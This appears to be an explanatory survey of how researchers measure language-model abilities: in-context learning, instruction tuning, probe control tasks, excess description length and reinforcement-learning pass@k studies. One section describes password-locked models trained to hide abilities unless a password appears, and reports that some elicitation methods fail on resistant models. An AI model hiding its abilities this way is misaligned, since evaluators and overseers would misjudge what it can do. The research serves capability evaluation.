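A *formal language* is a set of strings that obey a fixed rule. Researchers can generate as many strings as they like and use arbitrary symbols, so what a model learned from ordinary text gives it little help. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, most of which used formal languages. In the parity task, the model decides whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 0s, so the answer is yes for 0110 and no for 0111. Prompts contained up to 100 examples.

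De Wynter's standard for learning is stricter than the more common one, which tests the learner on questions from the same distribution as the examples. If the examples come from a distribution $P$, De Wynter also requires a low error on questions from other distributions $Q$ that follow the same rule.

The table gives the highest average over the four models for some of the tasks, and the best score of a conventional machine-learning program where the study had one. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a rule would score about 95%.

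| Task | Models with exemplars | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Is the number of 0s even? | 80% | 95% |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% | 72% |
| Do these moves lead through the maze? | 63% | – |
| Is this the right final balance for a vending machine? | 81% | 84% |
| What is the final balance? | 16% | – |

All of these except the last are yes/no questions, so guessing scores 50%. The models solved the first task and did little better than guessing on reversal and the maze. The average for reversal leaves out at least one model that ran out of space, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 77%. The conventional programs also had an advantage because they were trained on 2,000 items, while the models saw at most 100.

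Average accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 exemplars. If the exemplars only indicated a task that the models already knew, a few should usually have been enough, so the slow rise in accuracy suggests that the exemplars did more than that. But part of the rise came from the format of the answers. With two exemplars and no description of the task, the models averaged 16% on parity, far below guessing, largely because answers in the wrong format were marked wrong. The later exemplars may partly have shown the models how to write an answer that the marking program could read.

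De Wynter also replaced the description of each task with random words. Accuracy started very low, sometimes at zero, but with enough exemplars it came close to the accuracy with the real description, so the models must have worked out what to do from the exemplars. When random words replaced both the instructions and the worked steps in the exemplars, accuracy was much lower, averaging only 23%, though GPT-4 Turbo still reached 76% on one task with 50 exemplars.

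In a further test, GPT-4o received only exemplars with the answer "no". Its average accuracy was at least as high as with mixed labels, although it varied more. Like the results of Min and colleagues, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model infers the rule by comparing positive and negative cases. Most of the prompt styles also described the task, and the model may have relied on that description.

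A small random generator produced the strings for each task. De Wynter changed its probabilities so that different strings became common, while the rule stayed the same. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples in the prompt. On average, the decline was slight for most prompt styles. With chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its steps, it was nearly three times as steep as with a plain description, although these prompts had given the best scores on several tasks. The worked steps may have led the models to imitate features of the examples that had nothing to do with the rule.

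De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is genuine learning but not robust. The results support this for the models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024. The study left out models with built-in reasoning. De Wynter expects those models to do better but still have trouble with shifted questions and complex tasks.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness on rules that were even less likely to be familiar. Its languages came from randomly generated machines with just three internal states. A model's training data may have included parity, which is a textbook problem, but is unlikely to have included a particular random machine. The language models learned something from the exemplars, but they did worse than *n-gram models*, simple programs that predict the next symbol from short runs of symbols.

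### Whether instruction tuning replaces exemplars

Because the effect of examples in a prompt is hard to interpret, a tester might leave them out. Base models often fail without examples, while instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned on many tasks written as instructions with good replies, often succeed. That success doesn't by itself show that an instruction-tuned model has the ability unaided, because the fine-tuning may have helped.

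Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that instruction tuning and exemplars both direct a model to the relevant part of what it learned from its original training text, and that after instruction tuning, an instruction alone is enough to do this. If they are right, leaving exemplars out of the prompt doesn't remove their influence, because the model has already trained on thousands of solved tasks. This matters for claims about emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, because researchers often test for them with instruction-tuned models.

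The main evidence comes from Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models, using Llama 2 and Mistral base models with up to 13 billion weights and a collection of 37 tasks. They compared five arrangements:

- the base model with only the question;
- the base model with real exemplars;
- an instruction-tuned version with only the question;
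- a version tuned to write its own exemplars before answering;
- the base model with the exemplars that this last version had written.

The self-written exemplars test whether instruction tuning lets a model supply for itself what a user's exemplars would. If it does, an instruction-tuned model should be able to write exemplars for a new task that also help the base model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the tuned model could do this for new tasks.

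They also found that the instruction-tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as the base models did when given real exemplars. The instruction-tuned models solved no task that the base models could not solve with exemplars. Changes to the prompt affected both kinds of model in similar ways. Both did worse when "Premise" and "Hypothesis" became "Input 1" and "Input 2", and both did poorly on prompts in Scottish Gaelic.

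Similar scores do not establish that the mechanism is the same. Pupils taught by two different methods will all find long division harder than addition, so their scores will correlate across topics. The base and instruction-tuned models also had the same original training, and if it contained little about a subject, both will struggle with that subject. The five arrangements gave the most similar results on tasks unlike any in the tuning data. This would be stronger evidence if the models did well on those tasks, because two models that both guess also get similar scores.

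A comparison in *Illusion or Algorithm?* complicates the claim. On the interrupted sequences, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored 73.0%, while its base model scored 93.7%. The tuned version was also worse at copying the second word of four (30.0% against 40.0%), although it was slightly better at some classification tasks. Instruction tuning evidently does not strengthen every kind of in-context learning. It could still direct a model to familiar tasks in the same way examples do, but showing this would require an experiment on the model's internal activity. Researchers could record the activity that examples produce in a base model, copy it into a run without examples, and check whether instruction tuning produces similar activity in response to the instruction.

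The claim also risks becoming true by definition. Some researchers use "in-context learning" for any use of information in the prompt, and in that sense every instruction-tuned model that follows an instruction is doing it. The narrower claim, that the tuning replaces exemplars, is more interesting because it could be false. For example, there would be reason to doubt it if an instruction-tuned model reliably solved a new kind of task on which its base model failed with any number of well-chosen exemplars. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found no such case, but their models were small by current standards and only fairly lightly tuned.

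### A fair test without exemplars

The right test depends on whether the tester wants to know what the base model could do, or what the tuned model can do without practice on the task. In either case, a single score on a bare question is not enough. Here are invented scores for the film reviews, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model and prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| Base model, bare review | 5% |
| Base model, bare review, comparing the probabilities of the two labels | 71% |
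| Base model, exemplars with random labels | 80% |
| Base model, exemplars with correct labels | 84% |
| Instruction-tuned without tasks of this kind, instruction only | 82% |
| Instruction-tuned with tasks of this kind, instruction only | 93% |

The 5% score shows only that the base model rarely answers in the expected form. It may continue the review instead. The tester should therefore count unusable answers separately from wrong ones, and check which label the model gives the higher probability. In this example, scoring the more probable label as the answer raises the score from 5% to 71%. Adding exemplars with random labels raises it to 80%, and correct labels add only four more points, so the exemplars mostly indicated a task that the model could already do.

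The two instruction-tuned versions must share a base model, and their tuning data must differ only in whether it includes tasks of this kind. The version tuned without such tasks scores 82%, about as well as the base model with exemplars, as Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues would predict. The other version scores 93%, and the extra 11 points come from practice on similar tasks. A tester who had only that version could not tell how much of its success depended on the practice.

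Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran such a comparison for natural language inference, tuning separate models on data that included the target task, a related task, other kinds of language-understanding task, or only tasks that involve writing text. Scores tended to be higher when the tuning data were closer to the target, but the trend was not statistically significant with only two target tasks.

The tester also has to look for examples in less obvious places. An instruction may contain a worked example, and a company may put hidden examples before every user's request. A model that writes at length before answering can produce its own examples, as one version in the study by Bigoulaeva and colleagues was designed to do. The test questions should also be new.

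Even a base model may have had some of this practice, since some developers, including Qwen's, mix instructions and replies into the text they train base models on. To rule this out, a tester needs a base model with published training data and has to search that data for solved examples of the task.

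## Measuring how much the training supplied

A search of a model's training data can reveal which solved examples the model has seen, but not how much those examples contributed to a later success. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy on new questions of the same kind rises from 50% to 97%. The training could have taught the model the ability or elicited an ability it already had. Researchers mainly investigate this by repeating the training with part of the experiment replaced by something random, or by measuring in bits how much the model took from its training data.

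### Random labels

Random labels became a standard control in research on *probes*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a probe is a small program that researchers train to read a property of the word from that list, such as its part of speech. By 2019 probes could do this with high accuracy for many models, which suggested that the models had learned some grammar. But researchers had trained the probes on thousands of labelled sentences, so a probe might have learned the grammar from those sentences and used the model's numbers only to identify the word.

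Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn when the model's grammar was no help. Their *control task* used the same sentences and the same 45 labels as the real task, but assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label. If "cat" was assigned label 17, it had that label in every training and test sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

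They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The simplest was a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the model's internal numbers. Others had a hidden layer, which let them combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
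| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned an arbitrary list nearly as well as it learned parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe of this kind did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

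Training the probes on fewer sentences also made them more selective for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that the real task needs fewer examples than the arbitrary one, because a probe can learn a regularity from a small sample but can memorize a list only by training on every item.

Critics questioned whether the control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. The best program for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, which would work poorly for real grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. If the probe had done all the memorising, it should have scored equally well whatever model it was attached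 to. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on the control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real one. That made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

Control tasks are still in use, and what the tester should randomise depends on the suspected shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, presents them as a baseline for judging probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting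 a state's position. In one control, the researchers gave all states from the same position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that position alone could not explain a better score on the real labels. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

### Random weights

A tester can also keep the real labels and replace the model with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang ran their linear probe on a network that combined ELMo's vectors for single words using random weights. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, against 96.6% on the second layer of the real ELMo. ELMo's training on whole sentences therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, but selectivity, measured using the control task, was 20.6 on the random network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. The probe seems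 to have relied more on recognising individual words when it ran on the random network.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) took this control much further. A *transformer* is the kind of network behind most current language models. One table (the embedding) converts each word-piece into a list of numbers, many layers then process the lists, and a second table converts the result into probabilities for the next word-piece. Zhong and Andreas set the layers to random values, froze them, and trained only the tables. If such a network succeeds, its frozen layers must already be able to do the computation, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs.

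They tried four tasks, with networks of different widths. The width is how many numbers each list contains.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add on a clock face with 199 hours | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Recall the value that followed a given marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
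| Decide whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The wide random networks solved every task. The training data for clock addition did not include the test sums, so the tables could not simply have stored the answers. The trained tables also arranged the numbers in a circle, much as fully trained networks do on this task.

Zhong and Andreas attribute the result to the many different computations that a wide random network contains. Training the tables steers the inputs into a small part of the network's space where it already performs the right computation. A narrow network contains fewer computations. To check this explanation, they trained random networks to imitate small target networks, and the errors grew sharply as the targets' width rose from 12 to 32.

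The random networks did worse on other tasks. When Zhong and Andreas had networks memorise 262,144 arbitrary input-output pairs, a fully trained network retained 80.5% of them, while a random one retained 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The random network wrote mostly grammatical nonsense, such as "Max saw a loud noise coming from the tower."

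A model's success after light training is therefore not always evidence that its earlier training prepared it for the task. If a researcher trains only the tables of an existing language model and it learns to add, the same training might have worked on random layers. Calling addition a latent ability of the random network would mean that almost any wide network has a great many latent abilities. Training the tables for clock addition sets about 400,000 numbers, so the training could supply much of the ability. We need to know how much it did supply to decide whether to call the ability latent.

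### Counting the bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much the training supplied. It uses the *loss*, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Measured in bits, the loss on one question is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is that probability. The loss is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, about 0.1 bits when $p$ is 93%, and about 6.6 bits when $p$ is 1%.

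During fine-tuning, a program can record the model's loss on each example just before training on it. The *excess description length*, or EDL, is the sum of these losses minus what the finished model would have incurred on the same number of new examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ when the model first encounters it, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on held-out examples.

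Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with an example in which Alice sends Bob the answers to a set of questions they both have. They start with identical copies of a model. Alice sends the answers one at a time, using a code that gives shorter messages to answers the model assigns higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The total length of Alice's messages is the sum in the formula. If both had started with the finished model, the messages would have totaled about $n L_{\text{test}}$ bits. The excess is the information Alice had to send because the model had not yet learned the task.

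Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both end with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first model has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first four questions and 0.1 bits on each of the other 996. Its losses total 103.6 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 3.6 bits. The second model guesses on the first 500 questions, at 1 bit each, and has a loss of 0.1 bits on each of the rest. Its losses total 550 bits, so its EDL is 450 bits. The finished models perform equally well, but the second absorbed 125 times as much information from the training. This suggests that training elicited an ability the first model already had but taught it to the second.

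Just 3.6 bits can be enough if training only has to select a routine the model already has. Suppose a model has eight routines that each give a different answer to the first training question, and it gives each answer a probability of one in eight. The right answer then supplies 3 bits, which is enough to identify the routine the user wants for every later question. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example can show which kind of answer is right. Exemplars in a prompt can settle the same choice among familiar rules.

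*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, published in 2020, had already judged probes by code length instead of accuracy. The paper reports that this method, unlike Hewitt and Liang's, does not require choosing the probe carefully. Donoway and colleagues consider it one of the forerunners of their own measure.

### How the total grows with more examples

A single EDL value can mislead, especially if there are few training examples. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of $K$ separate facts, each of which the model learns from one example. If every question is about one of the facts, chosen at random, and learning a fact lowers the loss on it by $\Delta$ bits, the expected EDL after $n$ examples is roughly

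$$K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

Suppose a task has 100 facts, with a saving of 5 bits for each. The table compares the EDL per training example on this task with that of the earlier model, which learned its task after four questions.

| Training examples | Task settled after four questions | Task with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.036 bits | 1.3 bits |
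| 200 | 0.018 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0036 bits | 0.50 bits |

After ten examples, the model with 100 facts to learn has the lower EDL. It has learned so few of them that its test loss is still high, which cancels out most of the loss it incurred in training. How much the training supplies becomes clear only with more examples.

For this reason, Donoway and colleagues track EDL per example as the training set grows. If training elicits an ability the model already has, they expect EDL per example to fall from the start, because the first few examples supply nearly everything the model needs. If training teaches a new ability, they expect it to rise at first, because new examples become more useful as the model learns parts of the task, and then to fall once further examples repeat what the model has learned.

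Interpreting EDL also requires knowing how much the model's performance improved, because EDL is zero both for a model that learns nothing from 1,000 questions and for one that could already answer them all. Elicitation is a plausible explanation only when EDL is small and the improvement is large.

### Random labels again, and the format of the answer

If a tester chooses the answers to the 1,000 questions by tossing a coin, the EDL should be close to zero. The model's loss is about 1 bit on each answer when it first encounters it, and the finished model's loss on each new coin toss is also about 1 bit, so the two totals cancel. More passes through the data may let the model memorise every answer, but the sum includes only the first encounters, and the memorised answers do not help with new questions. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to near zero when they shuffled the labels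 in their experiments.

EDL can be negative. If memorising makes the model confident in wrong answers to new questions, its test loss might rise to 1.5 bits, and its EDL would be 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL cannot be negative if no training step is expected to make the model worse on new questions. In practice, meeting this condition often means stopping training before the model overfits.

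By contrast, EDL would be positive for Hewitt and Liang's control task. Their labels were random, but each word kept its label in the test sentences, so memorising the labels helped. EDL counts everything in the training that improves prediction on the test questions, whether a general rule or a list of arbitrary facts.

The format of the answers can distort the measurement. Suppose the training answers read "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", and the model initially gives this wording a low probability. The wording adds 5 bits to the EDL on each of the first four examples and nothing after that, while the model keeps guessing between yes and no. The EDL is 20 bits after ten examples, or 2 bits per example. It is still 20 bits after 100 examples, or 0.2 per example. The falling curve looks like elicitation, although the model has learned only the wording of the answers. If it started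 to learn the task later, the curve could turn upwards.

The measurement can also err in the other direction, overstating how much the training taught the model about the subject. A model that could already answer every question would seem to have learned 20 bits about the subject when it had learned them only about the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the words that carry the answer (here "yes" and "no"), or teaching the format before measuring.

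### What the experiments found

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used EDL to study fine-tuning in several families of language models. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant ability, a few bits in a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a comparable level of ability to a model that lacked it took orders of magnitude more information.

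It would be circular to classify a task as elicited because it took few bits, and then report that elicited tasks take few bits. To avoid this, a researcher has to control what the model knew beforehand. *Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments in which the EDL patterns depended on whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. Donoway and colleagues summarize one such experiment. When the researchers first taught a model multiplication written with an operator sign, it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information for the target task, and the EDL curve changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This is much better evidence than a comparison of different models or tasks, because the earlier training was the only planned difference.

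Other researchers have limited how many of a model's parameters (the individual numbers that training adjusts) the training may change. If a model gains the ability when very few of them change, the training cannot have stored much in them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measured how much of the performance gain from full fine-tuning could be recovered this way. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gain. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40% to 80%, recovering half the gain would mean scoring 60%. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

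A hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, fewer than the 2,000 needed to record the answers to 1,000 four-option questions. The restricted training therefore had little room to store answers or a complicated new procedure. But 50% was the upper end of the results, and on some tasks part of the gain may have come from learning the answer format.

A third approach allows any kind of addition to the model and counts its total length. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, were testing the idea that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and that later training only brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that can use the model to reach a chosen score:

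$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P : \text{score of }P\text{ with model }\theta\text{ on task }T\ge\delta\}.$$

The program may contain training examples, new values for some weights or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. No method can compute the shortest length in general, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. The tasks tested were mathematics problems, translation and following instructions. On some of them, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, was enough for strong performance.

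Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that reaching the highest scores with a base model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Much shorter programs reached the same scores once the developers had trained the model further. The 2025 experiment with random parameters showed a similar pattern, with the second half of the improvement taking far more parameters than the first. A small amount of information can bring out much of an ability, but the remaining improvement requires much more, so a single success may be partly elicited and partly taught.

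### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

These measures would be more convincing if researchers could check them against a model whose abilities they already knew. One way to get such a model is to hide an ability in it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models performed as if they lacked those abilities. The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password.

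Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover performance, even when they all came from a restricted domain. Success in that case is strong evidence of elicitation, because a few solved problems from one subject do not contain the skills needed for others. If performance recovers across subjects, the model must have had those skills already.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities. They tested password-locked models and a new kind of model designed to resist these methods more strongly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, but directly adjusting the models' internal activity did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it in the more resistant kind. They recommend fine-tuning where possible, and their results suggest that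 combining methods also helps.

A tester who had only prompted the resistant model would have wrongly concluded that it could not write the programs. Failure before training therefore does not show that a model lacks an ability, even if the tester has tried a range of prompts. The comparison also shows that a method can work on one kind of task but fail on another, so success on multiple-choice questions is not enough reason to trust the same method on programming.

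Failure after fine-tuning is better evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if the tester has shown that the fine-tuning can recover a hidden one. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can translate a rare language. The tester could take a similar model that can translate it, hide that ability, and fine-tune both models in the same way. If the fine-tuning recovers the hidden ability but has no effect on the model in question, that model probably can't translate the language. If neither model can translate it after fine-tuning, the test was too weak to support a conclusion.

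This check assumes that deliberately hidden abilities resemble the ones that models fail to show for ordinary reasons. The 2024 study warns that its locked models differ from natural cases. Researchers added the password lock to an ability that already worked. An ability that has only partly formed during ordinary training may need more practice before it works at all, and could be much harder to bring out.

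### The limits of the measures

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. If the developer set the learning rate much too low for the model that learned its task in four questions, the model might keep guessing for 500 questions before its answers improved. Its EDL would then be 450 bits instead of 3.6, even though its existing ability was the same. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend using the same training method when comparing EDL across models or tasks. Even then, one method may suit some models better than others.

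Counting parameters has the same weakness. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained 13 parameters of a Qwen model that had scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the score to 83%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91%. A tester who had tried only the worked solutions would have underestimated what 13 parameters could bring out. The measured gain also depends on the starting score. The paper quotes another team's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2% before training. From that baseline, the best result with 13 parameters is a gain of only about 3 points.

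A short program or a small change to the weights may still be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of producing it, which can include training on a large dataset. A six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits, yet someone who does not know it may need up to a million tries to open the safe. The program's length therefore indicates how much had to be added to the model, but it may be a poor guide to how much data or computation is needed to find that addition.

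EDL also doesn't measure how widely the model can apply what it learned. The test examples in the formula come from the same source as the training examples, so EDL would count the information behind a narrow routine, such as the one Olmo 3 may have learned from MuSR's murder mysteries, in the same way as the information behind a broad skill. Donoway and colleagues similarly note that a large EDL shows the model's predictions have improved considerably, but not whether the model improved by reasoning or by picking up superficial patterns.

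Because the test loss is an average over all the test questions, rare abilities hardly affect it. If a new rule saves 5 bits on each question it applies to, but applies to only 1% of questions, the average loss falls by 0.05 bits. If the ability is important in those few cases, testers need a separate test set made up of such questions. The theory also covers only fine-tuning on examples with known answers, and Donoway and colleagues leave its extension to reinforcement learning for later work.

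None of the measures has a sharp threshold at which elicitation ends and teaching begins. Donoway and colleagues report one possible marker. When they trained a small set of parameters instead of the whole model, the results became clearly worse than full fine-tuning once the model had to absorb more than a certain amount of information per trained parameter. That limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. They do not know why the limits fall where they do, and a result of 0.3 bits would fit neither range. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise found no principled length below which a program counts as only bringing out what the model already knew, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score.

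There may be no sharp boundary between what a model already knew and what training supplied, because a model can know a fact to a greater or lesser degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on the identifier codes for terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard medical vocabulary. Some codes were already latent, meaning that the model had information about them but did not reliably produce them as its most probable answer. The model learned these codes fastest. The paper tentatively suggests that fine-tuning strengthened existing weak associations for these codes, whereas the model had to form associations for the other codes from scratch. It therefore recommends measuring how quickly a model acquires each fact instead of sorting facts into known and unknown.

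## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Many recent language models owe much of their skill in mathematics and programming to *reinforcement learning from checkable answers*, usually called RLVR. The model attempts each problem several times without seeing a worked solution. A program then checks each attempt, either by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code on a set of tests. Attempts that pass get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the word-pieces in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

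Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to language models. It has produced programs that play Go better than any person, using strategies they discovered themselves, and many people expected language models to discover new ways of reasoning similarly. But the language model learns only from its own attempts, and training can reward a correct solution only if the model has already produced it. The training may therefore just make the model do more often what it could already do occasionally.

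### Success in many attempts

Researchers test this by comparing a model before and after the training on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary accuracy is the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), so it would make this model look incapable.

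A tester could estimate pass@k by making k attempts and noting whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three attempts include neither of them, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

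### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare many models before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
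|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 43 problems. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights, in a Llama model, and in programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. Six versions of the training algorithm gave similar results.

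Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved 19 of those. For only two problems, they then measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model was already likely to write such solutions.

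By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve, which makes its failure to rise after reinforcement learning more informative.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes an explanation for the decline. When a model rarely solves a problem, all of its attempts during training may be wrong. Training can then converge on a common wrong approach before the model produces the rare correct one.

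Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the training changes what the model can reliably do. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is too unreliable to count as having the ability, at least with that prompt. The pass@k results suggest that the training elicited the ability.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k gives credit for a right answer however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 256 attempts about 23% of the time and within 1,024 attempts about 64%. Some answers are also much more common than others. On a set of 7,500 mathematics problems, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that always answering "2" is right 2.69% of the time, and that guessing among ten popular answers can reach 20.6%. A base model might therefore catch up with a trained model by guessing widely rather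 than by reasoning better.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) recommends counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. With a threshold of 50%, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time no longer counts. This measures reliability and removes most lucky guesses, but it also leaves out the rare sound solutions that the dispute is about.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that base models might be guessing the answers. Their base models also caught up on programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, it had one for 5 of 6.

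It can be hard to judge whether reasoning is correct. One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct is to a problem about what 900 residents of a town own. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, although the total is 2,024. Later it subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model gets the right answer, 73. Because the method is sound, a lenient marker would accept the solution, but a strict one would not.

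In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, which they call CoT-Pass@K, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The training made little difference on two easier benchmarks, and none on one that contained many physics problems.

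Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer could improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time, sound attempts will earn rewards more often, and training will make them more common. They accept that this fails when a model has a faulty habit that happens to produce right answers.

Their evidence depends on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges, including the original one, on 720 correct solutions and on copies with errors they had inserted. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning.

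| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
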